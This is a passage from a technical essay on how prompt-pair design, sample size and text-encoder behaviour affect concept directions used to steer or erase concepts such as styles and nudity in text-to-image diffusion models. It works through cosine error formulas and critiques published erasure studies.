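Composition adds the style score to the content score without first projecting the style score onto a subspace. Its poor result suggests that the projection kept the content intact. But all the prompts that defined the style subspace used the same template, so the study did not measure how much mismatched prompts would have worsened the results.

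### Pairs that differ in more than the concept

Suppose that someone estimates a direction for age from pairs such as "an old man in a garden" and "a young man in a gym". The difference is *a* + *s*, where *a* is the step from young to old and *s* is the step from gym to garden. If a share *p* of the pairs has this change of setting and the rest are matched, the mean difference approaches *a* + *ps*. When *s* is as long as *a* and perpendicular to it, the cosine between the estimate and the age direction is

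1/√(1 + *p*²).

With *p* = 0.6, this is 0.86, or an angle of 31 degrees. Writing a thousand more pairs in the same way would reduce the sampling error but not this systematic error, because 60 per cent of the new pairs would have the same change of setting.

The damage also depends on how far the setting moves the vector. If *s* is *r* times as long as *a*, the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + (*pr*)²):

| Share of pairs with the change of setting | Setting step as long as the age step | Setting step three times as long |
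|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.32 |

If changing the setting moves the vector three times as far as changing the age, 20 per cent of the pairs can distort the estimated direction as much as 60 per cent did before.

A context shifts the mean difference only if it is more common on one side of the pairs than the other. If 60 per cent of the pairs put the old man in the garden and the young man in the gym, and the other 40 per cent do the reverse, most of the shift cancels and the cosine is 0.98. The safest way to get an exact balance is to combine every version of the concept with every context. *EquiSteer* (2026), which steers cross-attention, does this for gender. It matches nine male terms with nine female ones, such as "a boy" with "a girl", and combines each match with the same 14 contexts, including "on a beach" and "with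 kittens", to give 126 pairs.

The subspace in concept algebra is more sensitive to a bad prompt than an average would be, because one prompt with the wrong context can add an unwanted dimension to the span. Wang and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the leading singular directions, which may discard an isolated mistake, but it also subtracts the same baseline prompt from all the others. If the baseline "a mathematician in Art Deco style" also produced a city skyline, every difference would include the removal of that skyline, and the leading singular directions would probably include it too.

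In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) computed an age direction from the text embeddings of pairs like "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man". Moving along it changed people's gender as well as their age. The edit affected gender much less when they used "young person" and "old person" instead and averaged only the vectors at the words "young" and "old".

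They made both changes together, so the example doesn't show the effect of each one. Averaging over only the concept's own words should remove some of the context, but the amount removed depends on the encoder. In CLIP, the vector at "old" in "a old man" cannot reflect the later word "man", but in T5 it can. Balanced prompts are therefore still necessary. Ekin and Gandelsman use a language model to write them, and found in preliminary tests that smaller models wrote repetitive pairs, which weakened the balancing.

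### What the concept is contrasted with

Even when both prompts have the same context, the direction depends on the wording of the negative prompt, the one without the concept. In that prompt, researchers usually omit the concept, name its opposite or replace it with a neutral word.

Konovalova and colleagues use omission when they compare "an elephant in cyberpunk style" with "an elephant", which leaves the style to the model's default. In Wang and colleagues' theory, omission doesn't change the direction for a concept with two values. The score for "a person" is a weighted average of the scores for "a man" and "a woman", so "a woman" minus "a person" has the same direction as "a woman" minus "a man" but is shorter. But if the model already draws a man for "a mathematician", then "a male mathematician" minus "a mathematician" is close to zero, and small accidental differences between the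 prompts can determine its direction.

Omission causes more trouble with a style, because "in Van Gogh style" adds both a particular painter and the general look of a painting. Suppose three coordinates represent the painted look, Van Gogh and Monet, so that a plain photograph is (0, 0, 0), a Van Gogh is (1, 1, 0) and a Monet is (1, 0, 1). Omitting the style gives the difference (1, 1, 0), whose cosine with the Van Gogh axis is 0.71. Replacing Van Gogh with Monet gives (0, 1, −1), which has the same cosine because the painted look cancels but the direction now also points away from Monet. Subtracting the average of nine other painters, each with their own coordinate, raises the cosine to 0.95. Omitting the style would suit someone who wanted to remove painting in general, while subtracting the average would suit someone concerned only with Van Gogh.

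Opposites are a natural choice for concepts that form a scale. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used them for eight concepts, including happy and sad, old and young, and clean and dirty. They inserted 100 subjects into a fixed template, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The two sentences differ only in the last word, and they took the vector from that position. They also made image pairs by editing the same picture towards each extreme, with instructions to keep the subject, pose and background. They checked them all by hand and replaced the fewer than 5 per cent that failed.

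These models generate text and images as one sequence of tokens, so the results do not transfer directly to diffusion models. But they show that matched sentences can isolate a direction that also controls images. When applied in the middle layers of UniAR, one of the three models, directions computed from text had on average 84 per cent as much effect on images as directions computed from image pairs. The contrast between left and right failed in most settings, even though its sentences were matched in the same way.

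An opposite is a less suitable contrast for erasing a concept. Projecting out the difference between happy and sad would weaken both, and concepts like Snoopy have no opposite. A neutral word avoids weakening the opposite, but it gives a different direction. Ekin and Gandelsman describe their contrast for a smile as "smiling person" against "neutral face person" in one place, and as smiling against frowning in another. In concept algebra, a concept with three values (smiling, neutral and frowning) can have a two-dimensional subspace, so these two contrasts can point in different directions.

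There is evidence that such contrasts differ in FLUX.1's activations. Butt and colleagues found the same curvature for age as for curly hair, with the vectors for the middle ages lying off the straight line from preteen to elderly. The directions given by "elderly" minus "young adult" and "elderly" minus "preteen" are therefore not parallel, even though only the age changes in each pair.

### Aligned safe and unsafe prompts

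Keeping the context constant is harder for a category such as violence, because the unsafe act is often the main event in the scene. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer the activations of image generators away from unsafe content and found the existing prompt collections inadequate. I2P and similar collections are meant for evaluating a model's safety or detecting unsafe prompts, so they do not pair each unsafe prompt with a safe one that describes a similar scene. If the safe prompts are about parks and the unsafe ones about dark streets, a direction computed from them will also include the change from parks to dark streets.

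Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore built SafeSteerDataset, which covers 23 subcategories of sexual, hateful, violent, humiliating, illegal and disturbing content. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ten themes per subcategory and ten pairs of safe and unsafe prompts per theme, for a total of 2,300 pairs. The instructions required both prompts in a pair to describe a similar scene, with the unsafe one adding the violation. They included a good example, which paired two boxers touching gloves with a punch that draws blood, and a bad one, which paired a jogger in a park with a street fight. A separate text-embedding model then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, and only pairs above 0.7 were supposed to remain.

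Some of the prompt pairs are close to ideal. In one, both prompts describe a spiderweb tattoo on a person's elbow, and the unsafe version adds a swastika in the centre. Other pairs still change the scene. One contrasts a person chewing gum with a close-up of food rotting inside a molar (0.711). Another contrasts a diagram of a home's plumbing with an overflowing toilet (0.777), which changes the kind of picture as well as its content. In several pairs the unsafe prompt is much longer, which could add a component for length or detail to the estimated direction.

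A similarity threshold cannot prevent this. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 1.4), or about 0.77, and the cosine does not measure how much of that difference comes from the concept. A threshold may even reject a well-matched pair because the concept itself makes a large difference. The filtering also seems to have been loose, since the paper reports 2,300 pairs both before and after it, and one of the printed examples scores 0.684.

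The mean difference computed from these pairs was still useful. In the diffusion model Z-Image, it reduced the share of unsafe prompts that led to an unsafe image from 33.9 to 10.9 per cent, according to an automatic classifier. For ordinary prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. The argument that loosely matched pairs would give a worse direction is plausible, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test it, since all their experiments used the aligned pairs.

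### Concepts that the training data tie together

Two prompts that differ only in the words for the concept can still produce images that differ in other ways, because the generator may have learned that two things always occur together. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) studied this in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* by training small diffusion models on pictures of two coloured shapes, one partly behind the other. The captions had the form "a red triangle behind a green square". In one experiment, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle.

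These models could not separate the two concepts when prompted for blue shapes that were not circles, or for circles that were not blue. This undermines a contrastive pair such as "a blue triangle behind a red square" and "a green triangle behind a red square". The prompts differ only in colour, but if the first makes the model draw a circle, the difference between the noise predictions includes a change of shape. In concept algebra terms, the two prompts then do not have the same distribution over *W*. The text encoder has its own training data, so the text embeddings might still differ only in colour, but the generator would turn that difference into a change in both colour and shape.

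When two concepts are only partly correlated, specifying the unwanted one in both prompts helps separate them. Someone who wants a direction for a profession can write "a female mathematician" and "a female nurse", which keeps sex the same in both sets of images as long as the model follows the instruction. When the correlation is complete, as between blue and circle, the model fails to follow such instructions.

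The models still had some of the information needed to separate the concepts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues took images of the combinations missing from the training data and optimised a vector, added to the text embedding, until the model's noise predictions fitted those images. With this vector, the model produced the missing combinations with moderately high accuracy. The method needs example images of the target, which a prompt set cannot provide, so a direction estimated from prompts may miss a distinction the model can make.

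Weakening the correlation between blue and circles in the training data also helped. As the researchers added images of blue shapes other than circles, accuracy on such shapes rose rapidly, and accuracy on circles of other colours tended to rise too. They found a similar benefit when gender and hats were less correlated in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

Training captions can cause a related problem. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues left a property such as colour out of all the captions, prompts that named it produced the right value about as often as chance. Two prompts that differ only in that property would then give nearly identical distributions of images, and any remaining difference would have little to do with the property. Ekin and Gandelsman found a similar problem in a large generator, which drew five fingers whether the prompt asked for a hand with five fingers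 or six. The two prompts have different text embeddings, but moving from one to the other does not add a finger to the image.

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) identify a concept's subspace in a language model from the model's own distribution over words, using criteria that account for features that merely accompany the concept in the model's representations. They found that, by these criteria, removing a linear subspace erased most of the information about grammatical number (singular or plural). An image generator would need a corresponding test on its pictures, because comparing two prompts is not enough to tell which of the resulting changes belong to the concept and which only accompany it.

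## How much does the estimate vary with the number of prompts?

Even among well-matched pairs of prompts, the difference between the two embeddings varies. A text encoder always returns the same embedding for the same prompt, but adding "in Van Gogh style" changes the embedding of "a beach" slightly differently from that of "a city". An estimate from a few pairs therefore depends on which pairs it uses. Using more pairs of the same kind reduces this sampling error. The number needed depends on how much the difference varies from pair to pair and on the estimator.

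### The sampling error of a mean difference

Suppose that the true concept direction is the unit vector *v* and that pair *i* gives the difference

*d*ᵢ = *mv* + *r*ᵢ.

Here *m* is the length of the step that all pairs share, and *r*ᵢ is a remainder peculiar to the pair, which averages to zero over all the pairs one could write. Let *s*² be the average squared length of these remainders, which is their variance added up over all coordinates. If the pairs are independent, the remainders partly cancel, and the mean of *n* of them has an average squared length of *s*²/*n*. When they point in many different directions, almost all of that length is perpendicular to *v*. The mean difference then has a component of about *m* along *v* and about *s*/√*n* across it, so its cosine with the true direction is roughly

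*m* / √(*m*² + *s*²/*n*) = 1/√(1 + *s*²/(*nm*²)).

The table gives this cosine for three levels of noise:

| Pairs | *s*² = *m*² | *s*² = 4*m*² | *s*² = 16*m*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The first few pairs help most. The tangent of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is *s*/(*m*√*n*), so halving a small angle takes four times as many pairs. If *s*² = 4*m*², the angle is about 19 degrees with 35 pairs and about 10 degrees with 140.

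The formula depends on the ratio *s*²/*m*² but not on the number of coordinates, so a mean difference is usable in spaces with far more dimensions than there are prompts. The value 4 is only an illustration, but anyone with a few pairs can estimate their own ratio from the cosines between the pairs' differences. The differences from two separate pairs have a cosine of about *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²), so an average cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of 4.

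The ratio can also vary within a single method. SHIFT, Konovalova and colleagues' erasure method for FLUX, computes a separate direction at every token position from 20 pairs. If the ratio were 4 at one position, the cosine there would be 0.91. If the concept moved the vector only a fifth as far at another position, with the same noise, the ratio there would be 100 and the cosine 0.41. SHIFT scales both directions to the same length.

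Matching the contexts reduces *s*² itself. In the earlier example with four prompts, the style adds a step of 1 and the scenes lie at ±4. If someone independently picks a beach or a city at random for each prompt, the scene contributes a variance of 16 per side, so *s*² = 32. Reaching a typical cosine of 0.98 would then take 800 prompts on each side. If both sides use the same scenes, the scenes add no variance to the difference, and one pair is enough. Sentences that a language model writes separately about cats and dogs are closer to the random case, so the estimate needs more of them even if neither animal appears more often in any particular setting.

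The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, and prompts built from a grid are not. The 135 nudity pairs for SHIFT, for instance, come from only 15 descriptions of people and 9 contexts. Suppose that half of the variation in the step comes from the description and half from the context. The variance of the mean is then

(*s*²/2)(1/15 + 1/9) ≈ *s*²/11,

so the 135 pairs are worth about 11 independent ones. With *s*² = 4*m*², the cosine is 0.86, whereas 135 independent pairs would give 0.99. To reduce sampling error, one has to add new descriptions and new contexts, not just more combinations of the old ones.

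### Why principal components are less stable

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. A sample of prompts gives an estimate Σ̂ of this matrix, and a small error in the estimate can rotate a component by a large angle if another component has nearly the same variance.

The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version in which only the true eigenvalues appear. If θ is the angle between the true and the estimated *j*th component, then

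sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The numerator is twice the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the denominator is the gap between λⱼ and the nearest other eigenvalue. For the first component, this is the gap between λ₁ and λ₂.

If two perpendicular directions have true variances of 1.1 and 1.0 and no true covariance, but a sample shows a covariance of 0.05 between them, the first estimated component is 22.5 degrees away from the true one. With variances of 3 and 1, the same error would turn it by only 1.4 degrees. The bound on the sine of the angle is 1 for the small gap, which rules out no angle, and 0.05 for the large gap, which allows up to 2.9 degrees.

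An error of 0.05 is typical of a sample of about 440 prompts if the vectors are normally distributed with variances of 1.1 and 1.0. With 50 prompts the typical error is about 0.15, enough to turn the component by 36 degrees. Errors in the two variances add to this and can reverse their order. Yu and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a true variance of 3 has a sample value just under 2, and a true variance of 1 has a sample value of exactly 2. Each sample variance is wrong by only about half the gap between the true variances, yet the estimated component is perpendicular to the true one.

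A subspace can be stable even if the components inside it are not. Yu and colleagues extend the bound to groups of neighbouring components, and the denominator then includes only the gaps between the group's eigenvalues and the remaining ones. If the first two variances are 1.1 and 1.0 and the third is 0.2, the first two components may rotate freely within their plane from sample to sample, but the plane itself will hardly move. Projecting out the whole plane is therefore fairly repeatable, unlike projecting out only the first component. A rule that keeps enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance does not take these gaps into account, so it may cut between two nearly equal eigenvalues. Another sample of prompts could then change which directions the method removes.

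Pair differences are the best input for principal components, but they can have the same problem. Without centring, the sum of squares per pair is *m*² along the concept direction. If *s*² = 4*m*² and a quarter of this noise lies along a single context direction, the sum there is also *m*². The two directions then tie, and the first component is a mixture of them that depends on the sample. If the context direction held 30 per cent of the noise, it would come first however many pairs one added. The mean difference would still converge on *v*, because the context's contributions are positive in some pairs and negative in others, so they cancel in an average. They don't cancel in principal components, because squaring makes them all positive.

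Having fewer prompts than coordinates causes a further problem. Fifty vectors from CLIP's text encoder have 768 coordinates each, but after centring they span at most 49 dimensions. Their covariance matrix therefore has at least 719 eigenvalues that are exactly zero, even though other prompts would vary in those directions. This makes the matrix singular, meaning it has no inverse. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, needs that inverse. It multiplies the mean difference by it to discount directions in which the prompts vary a lot anyway, so it cannot run on these vectors without some correction.

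Principal component analysis can run on a singular matrix, but it finds only directions within the span of the sample and exaggerates the variance along them. If all 768 coordinates really had a variance of 1, the total of 768 would be spread over only 49 directions, giving each an apparent variance of nearly 16 on average. Adding prompts helps only slowly when a method joins all 77 token vectors end to end, as Wang and colleagues did for their "cat edition" of Stable Diffusion. With 59,136 coordinates, the covariance matrix remains singular until there are at least 59,137 prompts.

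### Directions learned by classifiers

The most detailed theory of sampling error in concept directions comes from work on image classifiers. A concept activation vector is the normal of a linear classifier that separates a network's activations for images with a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random images. This is the same estimator as the SVM normal, with images instead of prompts as examples. Concept examples are much harder to collect than random images, so Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random images, *N*, increases.

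Wenkmann and Garreau prove for logistic regression that the vector β<sub>N</sub> approaches a limit β<sub>∞</sub>, and that √*N*(β<sub>N</sub> − β<sub>∞</sub>) approaches a normal distribution. The variance of the vector therefore falls in proportion to 1/*N*, as it does for a mean. The proof assumes that a limit exists and that the random examples surround the average of the concept examples in every direction. Similar theorems cover SVMs and the mean difference. They also computed vectors for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in the image classifier ResNet-50, repeating each calculation ten times with new random images. The variances roughly followed the 1/*N* curve. They report the same pattern for tabular data, text and a model that combines text and images.

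The limit β<sub>∞</sub> still depends on the fixed concept examples. For a mean difference between two unpaired groups, the variance is σₓ²/*n* + σᵧ²/*N*, where *n* and *N* are the numbers of examples with and without the concept, and σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances within those groups. If the variances are equal and each group starts with 50 examples, adding unlimited neutral examples would only halve the variance of the estimate. Ordinary captions are easy to collect by the thousand, but once they far outnumber the concept prompts, adding more barely reduces the variance.

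Decisions based on a direction can vary even when the direction itself is stable. Researchers often use a concept activation vector to compute the share of a class's images for which moving along the vector would raise the classifier's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau show that this share can keep varying from run to run even as the vector settles, because the score for some images has zero sensitivity to movement along the vector, and a tiny change in the vector can make that sensitivity positive or negative. Some erasure methods depend on similar cut-offs. For example, CASteer edits only the image patches whose dot product with the concept direction is positive, so a small change in the prompt set could change which of the patches near zero it edits. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

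*FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute concept activation vectors, recommends at least 60 images per concept. Its test varied the number of concept images and random images together and measured how accurately the resulting vector separated the two. However, accuracy is a lenient criterion for judging a direction. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that different image collections could give vectors with low cosine similarity for the same concept. Using more images from one collection would not remove that difference.

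### Prompt numbers in image generators

Erasure studies usually vary the number of prompts and examine the resulting images rather than the direction. Gaintseva and colleagues did this for CASteer and concluded that as few as 50 prompts are enough to capture a concept well. The formula for the mean difference gives a cosine of 0.96 for 50 independent pairs if *s*² = 4*m*², and 0.87 if *s*² = 16*m*². Good images at 50 prompts could therefore come from directions with quite different errors, and they show mainly that CASteer works despite whatever error remains.

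DSS, the erasure method by Gong and colleagues, needs more. It asks a language model for many descriptions of a sensitive concept, reduces their text embeddings to a few principal components, and estimates how densely they lie around each point. The description at the densest point serves as the concept's centre. From there the program moves towards lower density and looks up the nearest harmless captions, which become the anchors. Gong and colleagues varied only the number of descriptions and measured how often nudity remained in the images:

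| Descriptions of the concept | Images that still show nudity |
|---|---|
| 64 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 6.0% |
| 256 | 0.0% |
| 512 | 0.0% |

They attribute the failures at 64 and 128 to an unstable centre, which leads to less suitable anchors. That is plausible, because a density is harder to estimate than a mean. The squared error of a mean halves when the number of prompts, *n*, doubles. The squared error of a standard kernel density estimate in *d* dimensions falls only as *n*<sup>−4/(*d*+4)</sup>, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about eleven times as many prompts.

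But the number of descriptions also affects the threshold DSS uses. The method edits an image only if a sensitivity score exceeds a threshold halfway between the highest score among the harmless anchors and the lowest score among the sensitive descriptions. The lowest of 512 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of 64, so adding descriptions tends to lower the threshold and make DSS edit more often, even if the centre and the anchors stay the same. The experiment does not separate this effect from the improvement in the anchors, so it is weak evidence that a direction needs 256 prompts.

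Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, measured both the embeddings and the erasure. Their method, TICoE, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion using pictures of the concept and a prompt bank, which is a list of descriptions written by GPT-5.0, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church". Each training step averages the bank's text embeddings using random positive weights that add up to one, then trains the generator to suppress whatever the average describes. The prompts therefore define a region of embeddings instead of a single direction, but the question of how many are needed is the same.

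Li and colleagues enlarged the bank from 5 to 50 prompts and computed the average cosine between the random mixtures and the embedding of the target concept. It rose at first and levelled off above 30 prompts. They take this as a sign that the bank then represents the concept fully, but averaging alone would produce such a curve. At the default setting, the formula for the weights implies that mixtures from banks of 10, 30 and 50 prompts cancel the peculiarities of single prompts about as well as equal averages of 6, 18 and 30 prompts would. The gain from each added prompt therefore shrinks whether or not the bank covers the ways people might ask for the concept.

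The erasure results do not level off in the same way. For the concept "gun", Li and colleagues report the share of prompts that still produced one, both for ordinary prompts and for two kinds of attack, UDA and P4D, that optimise prompts to bring the concept back:

| Prompt bank | Ordinary prompts | UDA attack | P4D attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bank | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 10 prompts | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
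| 20 prompts | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Default | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 40 prompts | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50 prompts | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The default is presumably a bank of about 30 prompts. Any bank is better than none against UDA. Every score is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests a test with 50 prompts. In that case, 6, 10 and 11 attacks succeeded against the banks of 20, 40 and 50, which is too close to rank them, and only one succeeded against the default. Chance in the test prompts does not easily explain so large a gap. Sampling error in the bank does not explain it easily either, because it should make a bank of 30 perform, on average, somewhere between banks of 20 and 40. Perhaps the default bank happened to contain better prompts, or the training runs differed for other reasons. Either way, the series does not establish an optimal number of prompts.

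In the supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* there is a more informative comparison, in which six other erasure methods use the same prompt bank as TICoE. Five of them also appear in the main test, and setting the two results side by side shows how the change of prompts affected both the attacks and the generator's ability to draw cameras, which resemble guns in shape or use. (The supplement gives one preservation score per method, apparently the one for cameras, since TICoE's own score is identical in both tests.)

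| Method | UDA attack, main test | UDA attack, shared bank | Cameras preserved, main test | Cameras preserved, shared bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.20 | 0.20 | 68% | 60% |
| UCE | 0.36 | 0.20 | 87% | 40% |
| SPM | 0.60 | 0.44 | 86% | 63% |
| FMN | 0.64 | 0.62 | 86% | 86% |
| Co-Erasing | 0.10 | 0.08 | 40% | 30% |

With the shared bank, UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights by formula, became much harder to attack but lost more than half of its ability to preserve cameras. Reducing sampling error alone would probably not have this effect. The bank contains different kinds of prompts from the ones it replaced, so it probably changed what UCE removed as well as how precisely.

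### Reading a convergence curve

An obvious way to check whether there are enough pairs is to see when the estimate stops changing much as pairs are added. Suppose someone has 35 pairs. They compute the mean difference from the first 5, add the others one at a time, and record the cosine between each running mean and the final mean. The cosine rises towards 1, and the number of pairs at which it reaches 0.99 appears to be the number the concept requires.

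The two means share data, however. The final mean contains all the pairs in the running mean, including their peculiarities. In the model above, the expected dot product of their noise is *s*²/*n*, where *n* is the final number of pairs, so the cosine between the mean of *k* pairs and the mean of all *n* is about

√((1 + *s*²/(*nm*²)) / (1 + *s*²/(*km*²))).

This equals the running mean's cosine with the true direction divided by the final mean's cosine with the true direction. The curve therefore always gives too high a value, and it always ends at exactly 1. With *s*² = 4*m*² and 35 pairs, the values are:

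| Pairs so far | Cosine with the mean of all 35 | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 35 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At 30 pairs, the error estimated from the curve is about 7 degrees, but the actual error is 20 degrees. The curve would rise even if the prompts had no concept in common. With *m* = 0, the cosine between the two means is √(*k*/*n*), which is 0.93 for 30 pairs out of 35.

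The number of pairs needed to reach a cosine of 0.99 with the final estimate also depends on the total number of pairs. It is 30 if the total is 35 and 66 if the total is 100, while reaching a cosine of 0.99 with the true direction takes about 197. This number can be compared between two concepts only if both have the same total number of pairs.

Used with care, the curve still contains some information, because one can solve the formula for the noise. If the cosine reaches 0.99 at a given point in a series of 35, the model implies:

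| Pairs at which the cosine is 0.99 | Implied *s*²/*m*² | Implied cosine of the final mean with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 0.94 |
| 34 | 78 | 0.56 |

A curve that reaches 0.99 after 10 pairs is good evidence that sampling error is small. If the curve reaches 0.99 only near the end, the sampling error could be almost any size, because getting there at 34 pairs instead of 30 implies sixteen times as much noise. Comparing the means of two separate halves of the pairs avoids using the same pairs in both estimates.

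Neither comparison can detect systematic error, because every running mean contains it too. Mismatched pairs can also make the curve look better. Suppose that each of the 35 pairs also changes the setting, and that this adds the same step to every pair, perpendicular to the concept's step and equally long. The combined step is √2 times as long as the concept's, so the same noise changes its direction less. The curve reaches 0.99 at 26 pairs instead of 30, although the direction the running mean approaches has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true one.

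## Why do different wordings of the same concept give different directions?

Adding more prompt pairs of the same kind makes the estimated direction converge, but the result depends on how the prompts word the concept. "A nude woman on a beach" and "a woman without clothes on a beach" describe much the same picture, yet a text encoder gives them different vectors, and prompt sets built on the two phrases can converge on different directions. This happens partly because the words carry other meanings besides the concept, and partly because the encoder represents each word differently depending on the rest of the sentence.

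### How the encoder mixes words

A text encoder starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token. At this point "green" has the same vector in every prompt, apart from a second vector that CLIP adds for the token's position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, which works like cross-attention except that the queries, keys and values all come from the text. Leaving out some details, each layer replaces the vector *h*ⱼ of token *j* with

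*h*ⱼ + Σ *a*ⱼᵢ *h*ᵢ *W*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub>,

where the *a*ⱼᵢ are the attention weights. In CLIP the sum covers token *j* and the tokens before it, and in T5 it covers the whole prompt. After a single layer, the vector at "green" already contains something of its neighbours, so "the" embedding of a word does not exist apart from a sentence.

This mixing can defeat even a perfectly matched pair. Suppose that the end-of-text token spreads its attention evenly over the words of the prompt. The context has *n* words, which contribute *c* on average, and the concept has *k* words, which contribute *v* on average. With the concept, the token collects (*nc* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*). Without it, the token collects *c*. The difference is

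(*k*/(*n* + *k*)) (*v* − *c*).

Although both prompts contain exactly the same context, it does not cancel when one is subtracted from the other, because the extra words take attention away from the words they share. The difference therefore points away from the context as well as towards the concept. Averaging over many pairs leaves a systematic error, because it replaces the individual context *c* with the typical context of the prompt set. Suppose two prompt sets have typical contexts *c*₁ and *c*₂. If these and the concept direction *v* are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the two estimates have a cosine of only 0.5.

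Replacing the concept with a neutral phrase of the same length avoids this. If the neutral words contribute *w* on average, the difference becomes (*k*/(*n* + *k*))(*v* − *w*), and the context cancels. Real attention is uneven, so some of the context will remain, but the calculation gives a reason to prefer substitution to omission that doesn't depend on what the words mean.

Leaving the concept phrase out of one prompt also changes the positions of the tokens after it. If each word is one token, adding "in Van Gogh style" to "a beach" moves the end-of-text token four places later, where CLIP adds a different position vector. Every pair with the same added phrase has the same shift, so averaging may not remove its effect. The problem is bigger for a method that compares the two prompts position by position, because right after "beach" one prompt has the word "in" and the other has the end-of-text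 token. T5 has no vectors for absolute positions, but word order still matters because T5 adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them.

### Which vector to read

In CLIP, the vector at the concept word, seemingly the most direct one to read, depends on word order because it can reflect only the words up to that point. The vector at "nude" can therefore reflect the scene in "a woman on a beach, nude" but not in "a nude woman on a beach". If the prompt only implies the concept, as "a woman without clothes" does, there is no single word at which to read the vector.

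The end-of-text vector can include what the whole prompt implies. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompts "a photo of woman without clothes" and "a photo of man without clothes", setting the cross-attention to the end-of-text embeddings to zero, a few embeddings at a time. With all of them suppressed, the model still drew a woman or a man, but with clothes on. Leaving one or two active was enough to bring the nudity back. A six-word prompt leaves 70 such positions, counting the padding, so this result fits the earlier finding that they hold near copies of one summary.

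The vector at "clothes" can reflect the word "without", but in these pictures that was evidently not enough to take the clothes off. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with this one example and give no counts. Their main experiment is stronger evidence. The first stage of TRCE rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention by formula, so that a prompt with nudity has the same effect as a similar prompt with clothed people. The formula needs an embedding from each prompt, and they tried several choices. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity, with the adversarial figures averaged over four sets of prompts:

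| Embeddings used for the edit | I2P prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.7% | 70.1% |
| Concept word | 22.8% | 53.1% |
| End-of-text | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| End-of-text and concept word | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| End-of-text and start token | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| All of these | 5.4% | 11.3% |

Editing the model's weights based on the concept word alone leaves most of the nudity in place, and adding the concept word to the end-of-text edit does not help. These edits don't measure a direction, but they show which embeddings contain what such an edit has to change. The result may not hold for other encoders. T5's training, for instance, does not make its end token a summary of the prompt.

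Chen and colleagues describe the start token's embedding as the one that contributes most to the picture, particularly its composition. But in CLIP nothing comes before the start token, so its vector is identical in every prompt and contributes nothing to any concept direction. Including it in the edit only constrains the matrices to keep their output for that token unchanged, which may be why the erasure became slightly weaker.

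Averaging over all 77 positions mixes the word with the summary in proportions that depend on the length of the prompt. End-of-text and padding vectors make up 91 per cent of the average for a six-word prompt, but 21 per cent for a 60-word prompt. If the prompts with the concept are longer than those without it, part of the estimated direction comes from this change in proportions.

### The choice of words

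Older work on word embeddings shows that word choice alone can change the result, because the surrounding sentence does not affect a word's vector in these embeddings. Researchers who measure bias in them represent a concept such as "female" with a short list of seed words, and different lists give different results.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers. In one test, they measured the cosine similarity between each of six lists of female words and a vector for unpleasantness. One list began "woman, women, she, her", another "lady, nun, heroine, actress", and a third "baker, counselor, nanny". The lists gave consistent results in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography. A prompt set that works in one model may therefore be a poor choice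 for another.

They also tested how well a direction separates the two lists of words used to compute it. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction and scored the distance between the lists' average ranks from 0 to 1. A gender direction computed from family words, such as "sister, mother, aunt" against "brother, father, uncle", scored 0.91. A gender direction computed from rarer words, such as "countrywoman, sororal, witches" against "countryman, fraternal, wizards", scored 0.38.

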